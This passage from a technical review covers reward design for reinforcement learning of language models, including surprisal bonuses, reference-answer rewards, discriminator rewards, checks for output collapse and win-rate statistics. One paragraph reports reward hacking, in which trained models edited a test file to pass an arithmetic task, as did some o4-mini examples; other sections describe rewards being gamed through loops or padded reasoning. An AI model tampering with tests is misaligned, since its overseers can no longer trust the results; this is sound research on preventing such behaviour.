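Yoon and colleagues tried this repair on Qwen3-1.7B. If a response met at least one constraint, its reward was

$$r = r_{\text{check}} + \alpha e^{-s},$$

where $r_{\text{check}}$ is the share of constraints met, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $s$ is the response's average surprisal given the request alone. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the surprisal.

| Training reward | Constraints met | Quality (out of 10) | Surprisal (nats per token) | Tokens |
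|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint check | 41.4% | 2.16 | 5.91 | 152 |
| Check plus likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 0.68 | 1,677 |

The check alone produced short, improbable answers, and adding the bonus made them long and predictable. The share of unique two-token sequences fell from 0.713 in the starting model to 0.177, so most of the text was repetition. Quality was lower than without the bonus.

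The bonus had this effect even though it was small. Lowering surprisal from 1.50 to 0.68 nats raises the bonus from 0.022 to 0.051, while the check is worth up to 1. GRPO's rescaling probably explains the effect, because the bonus alone determines the advantages whenever all eight responses to a prompt meet the same share of constraints.

This experiment also shows that a long run can collapse. If it used the settings of the main experiments, it covered about three million responses, roughly 75 times as many as a CME run, and had a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001) that didn't prevent the collapse. Unlike the main version of CME, though, it used a copy of the initial generator as the scoring model and averaged surprisal over the whole response.

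### A bonus with a floor and a ceiling

Yoon and colleagues' remedy is *Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following* (CALIF). For each prompt, it gives a fixed bonus when surprisal is within a certain range and withdraws the whole reward when surprisal is below that range.

1. Before training, the starting model answers the request with its constraints, then answers it again without them.
2. The same model computes the average surprisal of both answers given the request alone. The constrained answer sets a ceiling, $s_{\text{high}}$, and the unconstrained answer sets a floor, $s_{\text{low}}$.
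3. During training, the frozen copy scores each new response in the same way, which gives $s$.
4. The reward depends on where $s$ falls:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{check}} & \text{if } s > s_{\text{high}} \\ r_{\text{check}} + \alpha & \text{if } s_{\text{low}} \le s \le s_{\text{high}} \text{ and } r_{\text{check}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The paper uses log-likelihood instead of surprisal, so its upper bound is the floor here. A response above the ceiling fits the request less well than the starting model's attempt, so it may not address the request. A response below the floor is more predictable than a natural answer with no constraints, which meeting a constraint shouldn't require.

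Suppose the floor is 0.9 nats, the ceiling is 1.6 and the prompt has two constraints (all the figures are invented).

| Response | Constraints met | Surprisal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer | 2 of 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Full answer | 2 of 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Full answer that misses a constraint | 1 of 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Loop | 2 of 2 | 0.3 | 0 |

The loop now ranks last, but the one-word answer still ranks above the full answer that misses a constraint. If these four responses made up a group, GRPO would give the one-word answer an advantage of +0.75, making it more likely. CALIF works best when full answers in the group meet as many constraints as empty ones. With two one-word answers at 1.0 and two full answers at 1.1, the one-word answers get an advantage of −1 and the full answers get +1. A bonus of any size would give the same advantages, which may be why CALIF preserved quality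 at every value of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1.

In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, CALIF raised the average share of prompts with the constraints met from 27.0 to 34.6 per cent across the five model configurations, and kept average quality at 4.59, slightly above the starting level. The rise in the share was about two-fifths of the rise from the check alone, but many of the extra successes with the check alone were poor answers. On prompts where a model had failed the constraints before training and met them afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with the check alone and 0.28 with CALIF. On three other benchmarks, whose rubrics also cover the content of the answer, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons and the check alone did so in 14.

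Removing one bound at a time on Qwen3-1.7B shows what each contributes.

| Version | Constraints met | Quality | Surprisal | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bounds | 28.8% | 4.01 | 1.42 | 550 |
| No ceiling | 43.0% | 2.16 | 6.83 | 106 |
| No floor | 30.7% | 3.51 | 1.21 | 780 |

Without the ceiling, empty answers also earned the bonus, and quality fell as far as it had with the check alone. Without the floor, responses became longer and somewhat worse, but much less so than with the direct bonus, which had cut quality to 1.91. Neither the direct bonus nor the fixed bonus without a floor limits how low surprisal can go, but only the direct bonus keeps rising as surprisal falls. Fixing the size of the bonus therefore seems to have prevented most of the inflation, and the floor seems to have prevented the rest.

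The bounds are rough because each comes from one random answer. If the starting model answered the bare request again, the new answer would have an even chance of falling below the floor, $s_{\text{low}}$, so CALIF must give some ordinary responses no reward. The bounds can also be in the wrong order if the constrained answer is less surprising than the bare one. CALIF then gives no bonus, keeps the check's reward at or above $s_{\text{low}}$, and gives zero below it, so the starting model's constrained answer would get no reward. These flaws may not matter much in practice. When Yoon and colleagues estimated the bounds from eight answers of each kind, both a narrower and a wider range gave similar results.

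### Stronger KL penalties and LLM judges

A stronger KL penalty is a simpler way to preserve quality, but it removed nearly all the benefit of training. With the constraint check as the only reward, Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient in steps from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, quality returned to its starting level of 3.98, but the model met the constraints on only 23.0 per cent of prompts, against 22.2 per cent before training. CALIF improved constraint satisfaction and largely preserved quality even with no KL penalty. This comparison concerns empty answers, and nobody combined a strong penalty with the direct likelihood bonus, so we don't know whether the penalty would have prevented the loops.

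They also compared CALIF with a bonus from an LLM judge. A response that met at least one constraint earned the same 0.1 if the judge scored it above that judge's average.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraints met | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B: constraints met | Qwen3-4B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Starting model as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 | 39.3% | 5.23 |
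| Larger Qwen3 model as judge | 26.9% | 5.43 | 41.0% | 5.32 |

Training with the larger judge led to the highest quality for both generators, but that judge had the advantage of scoring responses with the same prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol later used to evaluate them. CALIF did better on the constraints. It also needs only one extra forward pass per response, whereas a judge has to generate a verdict. The larger judge also needs enough memory for its 30 billion parameters.

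CALIF assumes that the starting model already answers requests well. If that model loops on a prompt, the floor for that prompt drops to the surprisal of looping text, and similar loops can then pass as normal answers. All the models in these experiments had already learned to follow instructions, but a generator that sometimes loops before training, as the pretrained Qwen student did, would set some floors too low.

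CALIF also can't replace CME directly, because it doesn't rank responses within the range, as the constraint check does. A capped version of CME could reward lower surprisal only down to a floor. The floor could be based on the surprisal of human-written answers, since good text seems to have about the same surprisal as human text. No one appears to have tried this.

### Scoring a reference answer

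Some training methods need questions with known correct answers, and they score the predictability of the answer instead of the generator's text. The generator writes its reasoning, the trainer appends the correct answer, and a model computes how probable that answer is given the reasoning. Reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable earns a higher reward. Repetition can't raise the score directly, because the generator doesn't control the scored text. In most of these methods, the generator itself computes the probability, so there is no fixed verifier.

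Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced a version called VeriFree. If $z$ is the reasoning and $a^*$ the reference answer, the reward is

$$r = p(a^* \mid x, z).$$

When only one string counts as correct, this is exactly the chance that the generator will answer correctly. If that chance is 30 per cent after some piece of reasoning, an ordinary answer checker would give 1 or 0 depending on which answer the generator samples, while VeriFree always gives 0.3. The average is the same, but VeriFree's training signal is less noisy.

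VeriFree also trains the generator to produce the reference answer, weighted by the same probability. Without this weight, training on the answer after incorrect reasoning would teach the generator to contradict that reasoning, for example by giving the correct answer, six, after concluding that seven apples remain.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, VeriFree raised the accuracy of the pretrained Qwen3-8B from 59.8 to 67.2 per cent. Training with a separate model that checked answers raised it to 65.9 per cent. The two methods performed about equally well for smaller generators. Zhou and colleagues trained for up to 4,000 updates without a KL penalty. The 8B model's average response length grew only from 613 to 776 tokens, so there was no sign of widespread looping.

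VeriFree's training data included only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, because the probability of an exact match shrinks quickly with length. VeriFree also gives no credit for other ways of writing a correct answer, such as 1.6 instead of 8/5, although accepting several forms improved mathematics scores only slightly.

To handle longer answers, *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, so one unexpected synonym has much less influence. Suppose the reasoning gives a three-token answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and other reasoning raises the first to 0.05. The product grows fivefold, but the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55. In the paper's tests, replacing the average with the likelihood of the whole sequence cut accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science questions, from 55.4 to 33.5 per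 cent.

RLPR also subtracts the score the answer gets with no reasoning, and sets any negative result to zero. Subtracting the same number from every response to a prompt makes no difference to GRPO, which already subtracts the group's mean. The benefit Yu and colleagues report, 2.7 points on TheoremQA, must therefore come from the zeroing or from chance. Responses whose reasoning lowers the answer's score all get zero, so the generator no longer learns to prefer the least bad of them.

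Across seven benchmarks, RLPR averaged 53.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 52.6 for rule-based answer checking and 49.4 for VeriFree. Yu and colleagues found an average correlation of only −0.06 between the reward and response length. In the collapsed distillation run, however, the responses that scored highest under the teacher were longer and more repetitive. The RLPR correlation comes from samples of an existing model and could change once training optimises the reward.

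A reference-answer reward doesn't penalise repetition either. In RLPR, the trainer replaces the generator's answer with the reference answer before scoring, but still reinforces the whole original response, including the replaced answer. A generator that reasoned well and then repeated its answer 50 times would earn the same reward as if it had given the answer once.

### Reasoning that explodes or disappears

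The protection against loops can also fail through the details of the formula. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NOVER*, reward reasoning that lowers the perplexity of the reference answer, but they adjust the perplexity for the length of the reasoning:

$$P = \exp\left(\frac{s^*}{1 + \ln |z|}\right),$$

where $s^*$ is the reference answer's average surprisal and $|z|$ is the number of tokens of reasoning. Lower values of $P$ are better. If $s^*$ is 1.2 nats, then $P$ is 1.44 after 10 tokens of reasoning and 1.16 after 1,000, although the answer is no more predictable. Padding the reasoning therefore improves the score. The size of the improvement hardly matters, because NOVER turns the scores into ranks within each group.

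When Liu and colleagues used only this reward and one for correct formatting, the reasoning became extremely long and garbled in some runs. In others, it shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the question. They attribute both failures to training changing the generator so that the scoring model no longer matched it. The length adjustment may have contributed to the long outputs, but it can't explain the short ones.

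Liu and colleagues made three changes:

- They moved the scoring model a tenth of the way toward the current generator every 100 updates.
- They gave extra reward to a response that had both shorter reasoning and a better score than others in its group.
- They gave no reward for reasoning in badly formatted responses.

Updating the scoring model helped a lot, but the reasoning still sometimes became extremely long. With all three changes, training stayed stable for more than 200,000 updates.

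The complete method raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy from 31.1 to 47.3 per cent across seven tasks, including translation and story writing. Supervised training on the same reference answers reached 38.9 per cent. The gains were smaller and less consistent for other model families. Liu and colleagues report on the project's web page that Mistral-7B got slightly worse on one of three reasoning sets. NOVER also did worse than supervised training on questions with false premises, because the generator rarely refused to answer, so training had few refusals to reinforce.

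*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of these rewards. It covers two models of about three billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with short answers and on tasks with long answers, including proofs. The table gives results for the Qwen model. In the last row, the model learned to write the reference answer without reasoning first.

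| Reward for the reasoning | Accuracy on short answers | Perplexity of reference proofs | Length of reasoning before proofs (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.2% | 3.27 | 226 |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 56.5% | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average probability, as in RLPR | 57.4% | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 2.77 | 5 |
| Supervised training, no reasoning | 18.3% | 2.77 | 5 |

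All three rewards worked on short answers, but the model learned nothing from proofs when the reward was the plain probability. The starting model's average surprisal on these proofs was 1.18 nats per token, so a 200-token proof would have a probability of about $10^{-103}$, and differences between numbers that small have no effect on training.

The other two rewards lowered perplexity, but only by eliminating the reasoning. Under the log-probability reward, only five formatting tokens remained, and the result was the same as supervised training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a likely cause in the starting model, where longer reasoning was associated with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, so training favoured short reasoning from the beginning. On short-answer problems, the reasoning also shrank at first but then recovered. On proofs, KL penalties and penalties for short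 reasoning kept the reasoning longer but made performance worse.

More training may help. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues used a related reward and eventually beat supervised training on long answers, after about ten times as much training. In their own comparison on long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only how predictable the reference text was, not the quality of what the models wrote. Liu and colleagues did evaluate generated stories, and found that NOVER outperformed supervised training by 13 percentage points with the larger Qwen model.

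Any of these methods would need reference answers for open-ended prompts, but such answers often exist already. Someone could test both kinds of reward on the CME prompts with the UltraFeedback responses that Gorbett and Shirazi discarded.

### Checking correctness and resemblance to human text

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use example texts in another way. Their method, VARL, trains a second model called a *discriminator* to tell human-written responses from the generator's. The reward is

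$$r = \text{correct}(y) \times D(y),$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 or 0 and $D(y)$ is the discriminator's probability that a human wrote the response. The discriminator keeps learning as the generator changes, so it isn't a fixed verifier.

An ideal discriminator gives a response with some feature a score of $D = h/(h + p)$, where $h$ is the share of human responses with that feature and $p$ is the generator's share. About 10 per cent of human stories in their data had an ominous tone. An ominous story would therefore get a $D$ of 0.17 if half the generator's stories were ominous, and 0.5 if 10 per cent were. The reward for a feature falls as the generator overuses it. This also happens in distillation, but not with a surprisal reward.

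Story writing has no correct answer, so Damani and colleagues counted a story as correct if an LLM judge preferred it to a human-written one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, measured by a different judge. Training on the first judge's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories were ominous and about 30 per cent were overwritten. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix of styles. In a bug-fixing test, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent with small, human-like edits, whereas models trained only on correctness tended to rewrite the whole program.

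The largest difference came in an arithmetic task that let the generator edit the file containing the test. Training on the test result alone led to reward hacking in more than 96 per cent of cases, even with a KL penalty. With VARL the rate was 1 per cent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. VARL achieved this even though a tenth of its examples, which came from another AI model, o4-mini, also tampered with the test.

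Multiplying the two scores, rather than adding them, keeps the reward for tampering small when $D$ is low. Suppose a tampered response passes the test but has a $D$ of 0.02, while an honest failure has a $D$ of 0.5. Adding the scores would give 1.02 for tampering and 0.5 for the honest failure, while multiplying gives 0.02 and 0. Tampering still scores slightly higher, but Damani and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so this small difference has little effect. With the division, one tampered response grouped with seven honest failures would get an advantage of +2.65.

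Training two models against each other is unstable, so Damani and colleagues needed several precautions, such as mixing old responses into the discriminator's training data and pausing its updates whenever it became too accurate. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's responses swung between long and short. Giving the discriminator a short summary of each story's plot, style and tone instead made training more stable. But a summary might omit that a paragraph appears three times, so a discriminator given only the summary could miss repetition within a story.

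VARL needs both a quality check and thousands of example texts, and the discriminator can't replace the quality check. When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness score, the stories stayed close to human ones in style but won only slightly more often, and bug-fixing accuracy did not improve.

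## Finding collapse in samples

Checking whether any of these methods has worked requires examining the generator's text as well as its reward. The table lists the samples to examine and the measurements to take for each form of collapse.

| Form of collapse | Sample to draw | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition within a response | One response to each of many prompts | Unique n-grams, compression ratio, length, truncation rate |
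| Sameness across samples | Several responses to each prompt | Self-BLEU, embedding distance, number of distinct answers |
| Generic content across prompts | Responses to many different prompts | Overused phrases, swapping the prompts |

### Repetition within a response

An *n-gram* is a sequence of *n* words or tokens, and the *unique n-gram fraction* is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number. The 14 words of "the sea was calm and the sea was calm and the sea was calm" form 13 two-word sequences, but only five are different: "the sea", "sea was", "was calm", "calm and" and "and the". The fraction is therefore 5/13, or 0.38. It is 1 for "the sea was calm and the boat drifted slowly past the old stone harbour", which also has 14 words.

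A loop that repeats every five words contains at most five different two-word sequences, so the fraction of distinct pairs approaches zero as the loop continues. The fraction also falls as good writing gets longer, though much more slowly, because pairs such as "of the" recur. Comparisons are fair only between texts or windows of similar length. Four-word sequences rarely recur in ordinary prose, so they distinguish it from loops better than pairs do.

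*Compression ratio* is a text's size divided by its size after compression. Programs such as gzip replace repeated strings with short references to earlier copies. A 30-character sentence copied 100 times shrinks from 3,000 bytes to fewer than 100, a ratio above 30, while ordinary English prose of that length has a ratio of about 2. This measure doesn't require a choice of *n*. Compressing several responses together also reveals passages they share.

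Length and truncation rate are easy to record. They catch loops that run to the token limit but miss those that end earlier, like the ".slfwith" response. For all these measures, the share of bad responses is more informative than the average. If 2 per cent of responses loop and have a unique fraction of 0.05, while the rest have 0.95, the average is still 0.93.

Repetition can also increase under rewards that don't involve surprisal. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3-4B to write short stories. One used a judge's score on a fixed list of criteria. In the other, the paper's own method, RcRL, a frozen copy of the model compared pairs of stories on criteria introduced one at a time. The untrained model scored 11.51 on n-gram repetition, where lower is better, the fixed-list model 13.58 and the RcRL model 7.52. The paper gives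 one score per model with no margin of error, so the fixed-list model's two-point rise may be partly chance.

Some of the fixed-list model's stories also contained stray non-English tokens. In one, a string of symbols replaced what was presumably the number of years a reporter had covered small-town oddities. An n-gram count can't detect a fault that occurs once. Searching for characters outside the expected alphabet might detect it, as might checking the highest single-token surprisal in the response. A surprisal reward should discourage this fault, because a verifier would assign such tokens a very low probability.

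### Why one greedy response is not enough

Suppose a generator gives three acceptable responses with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and each begins with a different word. After training, it always gives the first. Greedy decoding returns the first response before and after training, so it shows no change. Eight random samples would contain 2.85 different responses on average before training and one afterwards. The chance that all eight would match before training is about one in 1,100.

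Gorbett and Shirazi evaluated CME on 805 greedy responses, one per prompt, so their evaluation couldn't detect a loss of variety across samples. They drew eight rollouts per prompt during training, which could have shown such a loss, but they report no measure of diversity.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides direct evidence that greedy decoding hides differences in variety. Parikh asked 105 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1, for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each at a requested temperature of 1. Most of the models with the most unusual answers had received either little further training or training in a persona. When Parikh repeated the test with greedy decoding, these models' answers became more like those of the other models. Their most probable answers were fairly ordinary, and much of the difference came from the other answers they sometimes gave.

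The sampling temperature should match the one used in deployment. A generator that varies its answers at a temperature of 1 may hardly do so at 0.3, so testing at a higher temperature than users will get overstates the variety they will see.

### Sameness across samples

*Self-BLEU* measures how much wording a generator's responses to the same prompt share. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU computes this score for each response, using the other responses as the references, and averages the results. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow past like a stream" would score low, although they express the same idea.

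*Embedding distance* comes closer to measuring meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones, and the distance is 1 minus the similarity.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, sampled at a temperature of 1. The study tested more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail. The average similarity between a model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

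These numbers exaggerate the sameness, because any two answers to one request share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of the models. They looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge somewhat. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, and Jiang and colleagues now describe their random pairs as only a reference point for the similarity scale.

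For a training run, a better baseline is the same generator before training, on the same prompts. Even then, a change in distance can come from formatting. In a pilot with longer answers, Parikh found that Ernie 4.5 scored as the most unusual model in content on an embedding measure, mainly because of its wordiness and layout. When limited to one-word answers, Ernie 4.5 was among the more conventional half of the models.

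*Counting distinct answers* avoids this problem but requires a rule for when two answers are the same. For one-word answers, exact matching is enough. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the tree answers in Parikh's census, and "serendipity" made up 46 per cent of the answers when models could pick any word. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

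For longer answers, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different only if someone who had read one would benefit from reading the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human label on 79 per cent of the remaining 100 according to the main text, but 71 per cent according to an appendix. They then sampled ten responses to each of 1,100 prompts at a temperature of 1. The models are old, but the results show why quality should be measured alongside variety.

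| Model | Distinct responses out of 10 | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Utility combines variety with quality. A response that duplicates an earlier one scores zero, and any other response gets its quality score, with later responses weighted less. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct responses, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's because many of them were poor.

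More capable models tend to produce less varied outputs. *NoveltyBench* found this within several model families, and *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.59 between diversity on the *Artificial Hivemind* requests and scores on the MMLU-Pro exam. Some loss of variety may therefore accompany real improvement, especially if a generator just stops giving wrong answers.

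To distinguish real narrowing from the elimination of errors, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone. On a set of programming problems, 38 per cent of the lost diversity was among correct answers, and most of the rest came from eliminating errors. On prompts with format instructions, the figure was 83 per cent, so most of that loss was real narrowing. In story writing, which has no correct answers to filter by, the effective number of different stories in 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judge preferred the new stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

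### Generic content across prompts

Stock phrases are the easiest sign of collapse to count. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model and divided each phrase's frequency by its frequency in human text. In Gemma 3 12B's stories, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human writing. The sequence "heart hammered ribs", which leaves out small words such as "against her", was 1,192 times as common. They also found that the template "It's not X, it's Y" was up to 6.3 times as common as in human text.

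The largest ratios reflect a word's rarity in human text as much as its frequency in generated text. If "Elara" appeared once in every 100 million words of human text (an invented figure), a ratio of 85,513 would mean about one use in every 1,200 words of Gemma's text. For monitoring training, comparing phrase frequencies with those of the untrained generator is more useful, because it shows which phrases the reward has made more common.

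Paech and colleagues also found that models from the same family overuse similar phrases. This suggests a test for CME that nobody seems to have tried. The verifier in CME's main experiments was a Gemma model, so if a Qwen generator used Gemma's stock phrases more often as training went on, that would be evidence of drift towards the verifier.

Writing can get worse even as unwanted phrases become rarer. When Paech and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma away from a list of 8,000 phrases, those phrases became 81 per cent less common, but variety of wording fell to 74 per cent of its original level and a judge's quality score fell from 67.8 to 54.6. Their own training method, which changes only the probabilities around the start of an unwanted phrase, removed slightly more of the phrases and left the quality score almost unchanged.

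Generic answers needn't share any particular phrase, so it also helps to swap the prompts. A reply that would serve just as well for an unrelated question is too general. The verifier can automate a rough version of this test. For a response $y$ to prompt $x$, and a different prompt $x'$, the gap is

$$g = s(y \mid x') - s(y \mid x),$$

where $s$ is average surprisal. Suppose a vague reply averages 0.90 nats per token with its own prompt and 0.95 with the other, while a specific answer averages 1.2 and 2.6 (all invented). The gaps are 0.05 and 1.4. The vague reply earns the higher surprisal reward, but its small gap gives it away. The test needs one extra forward pass per response. The swapped prompts should ask for the same kind of text, because swapping a poem with a computer program would produce a large gap for almost any response. A response that merely restates the question would also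 have a large gap, so the test can't replace reading.

### What the printed CME samples show

For each of four generators, Gorbett and Shirazi print one example that an LLM judge scored as a win and one it scored as a loss. The clearest loss is an answer about the capital of Australia. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B answers correctly in a six-word sentence. The CME-trained Qwen model begins with the same sentence but continues to 97 words, adding that Canberra is Australia's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has more than three million people. Canberra is inland in the south-east, has about half a million people and is much smaller than Sydney.

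This paragraph would pass a repetition check, because 85 of its 96 two-word sequences are distinct. Its length would stand out, and it might also fail the swap test, since a sentence about "beautiful scenery, rich culture, and advanced technology" could describe almost any city.

The other three losses also put false details in fluent prose:

- Asked who first sang lead for the band Starship, the untrained Llama model says that it doesn't know. The trained one says it can find no such band, then supplies a founding date, an invented former name and a singer.
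- A trained SmolLM2 model, greeted as Obi-Wan Kenobi, replies in character but claims to come from the planet Naboo.
- Asked to solve $3x + 10 = 5(x - 2)$, a trained OLMo model sets out four tidy steps, loses the left-hand side in the second and concludes that $x = 0$. The answer is 10.

The losing answers all look good but contain something false. Not all the examples involve extra length. The Obi-Wan reply is about as long as the one printed beside it, and in one of the wins, on vaccination, the trained model's answer is the shorter of the two.

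One of the wins has the same fault. Prompted to describe the novel *Matilda*, an instruction-tuned model wrongly writes that the heroine can talk to animals. The CME-trained model avoids this mistake but gives Matilda a "supportive family" and makes Miss Honey her aunt. In the book, her parents neglect her and Miss Honey is her teacher. The instruction-tuned model describes the parents correctly.

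A reward for predictable text could explain this pattern, because filler about a city is easy to predict. But a competent verifier should assign high surprisal to "northern coast" after "Canberra", and the paper doesn't give the surprisal of these sentences. Scoring the paragraph token by token would show whether the false claims themselves had low surprisal or only the filler around them did.

Selected samples can show that a fault occurs, but not how often. The eight responses here include equal numbers of wins and losses because they were selected that way, and the absence of loops among them is only weak evidence that loops are rare. Even if the eight had been chosen at random, finding no loops would be compatible with a true rate as high as 31 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Finding none in all 805 responses would put that limit below 0.4 per cent.

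Readers also can't always tell from the samples what training changed. For SmolLM2, the paper prints answers from a separately tuned model instead of from the checkpoint where CME training started. A better test would be to collect answers to 100 random prompts from the same generator before and after training, and count the false statements in each set.

### A monitoring routine

In Motwani and colleagues' fixed-list run on story writing, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve. Entropy fell to 73 per cent of its starting value, compared with 93 per cent under RcRL. When they trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, scores on that criterion rose steadily, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

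A routine for a surprisal reward could work as follows.

1. **Before training**, choose about 200 prompts that won't appear in training. Draw 16 responses to each at the deployment temperature and record every measure. Score the responses with the planned reward, as Cui and colleagues did with their teachers, and read the best-scoring ones for each prompt.
2. **Every ten updates or so**, repeat the measurements on the same prompts. Luo and colleagues' students collapsed within about 30 steps, so a check every 100 could miss the whole change.
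3. **Plot the curves together**: reward, entropy, length, truncation rate, repetition, distinct answers and quality. The quality score must come from something other than the verifier's probabilities. If human-written answers to the prompts exist, mark their average surprisal on the reward plot for comparison.
4. **Read the rollouts** with the highest rewards, the longest ones and a random selection. The first two groups are where exploitation is most likely to appear, and the random group shows whether it has become typical.
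5. **Return to an earlier checkpoint** if the reward is still rising but quality has fallen for several checks in a row.

Reading the samples is still necessary because a summary number doesn't show what the problem looks like. *Beyond One Output* (2026) notes that diversity scores can show that responses are alike but not how. Low diversity could mean that every story has the same plot or only that every story opens with the same sentence, and these problems may need different remedies.

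Changes in entropy are also easy to misread. Entropy should fall when a generator becomes rightly confident about factual questions, and it can rise early in a collapse, as it did for the GLM student. Plotting entropy separately for factual and open-ended prompts makes a fall easier to interpret, because only a fall on open-ended prompts is likely to mean that the generator has lost good alternatives.

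## What win rates show and miss

The quality curve in a monitoring routine often comes from win rates. A win rate can show that a generator's individual responses have improved, but it depends on the opponent and the judge's preferences, and it does not measure variety across samples.

### From verdicts to a percentage

To compute a win rate, an evaluator has two models answer the same prompts. A judge sees each pair of responses without names and picks the better one or declares a tie. Over $N$ prompts, the win rate is

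$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{N}.$$

Suppose a trained generator wins on 400 of 805 prompts, ties on 45 and loses on 360. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is 422.5/805, or 52.5 per cent. The split into wins, ties and losses is invented, but the number of prompts and the win rate match CME's weakest result against a starting checkpoint.

Another 805 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different number. If the two models are equally good, the standard error is

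$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} = 0.0176,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. Ties make it slightly smaller. A win rate of 52.5 per cent is therefore only 1.4 standard errors above 50, and a generator no better than its opponent would do at least that well about one time in 13. CME's best result, 71.4 per cent, is 12 standard errors above 50, so chance can't explain it.

Several weak results can provide stronger evidence when combined. CME's two instruction-tuned generators had win rates of 52.5 and 53.3 per cent against their starting checkpoints. If the errors are independent, the average of 52.9 per cent is 2.3 standard errors above 50, which is moderate evidence of a small gain. However, the standard error accounts only for the choice of prompts. A different random seed for training or a different judge could also change the result.

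The order of the two responses matters too. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared pairs of responses in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in 78.8 per cent for Gemma 2. Inconsistency alone would produce at most 50 per cent, because a judge that independently picks a given response with probability $p$ each time changes its choice with probability $2p(1-p)$. The judges must often have chosen a position, usually the first, whatever the responses contained.

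Evaluators can randomise the order, as Gorbett and Shirazi did, or judge each pair both ways and count a reversal as a tie. Both methods stop position from favouring one model, but they also pull the win rate towards 50 per cent. Suppose a judge always picks the first response on 55 per cent of pairs, and picks the trained generator's response on 70 per cent of the rest. The win rate will be about 59 per cent. A modest win rate can therefore mean that the models are similar or that the judge often chooses by position.

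### The choice of opponent

One CME run started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B. Its win rate ranged from 44 to 95 per cent, depending on the opponent.

| Opponent | Before CME | After CME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B with only general pretraining | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B (the starting checkpoint) | 50% by definition | 53.3% |
| Instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B | 42.2% | 44.2% |

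Almost all of the 94.8 per cent comes from the instruction tuning that Llama received before CME. The comparison with the starting checkpoint isolates what CME changed, and the comparison with Gemma shows how the trained model ranks against one someone might use instead.

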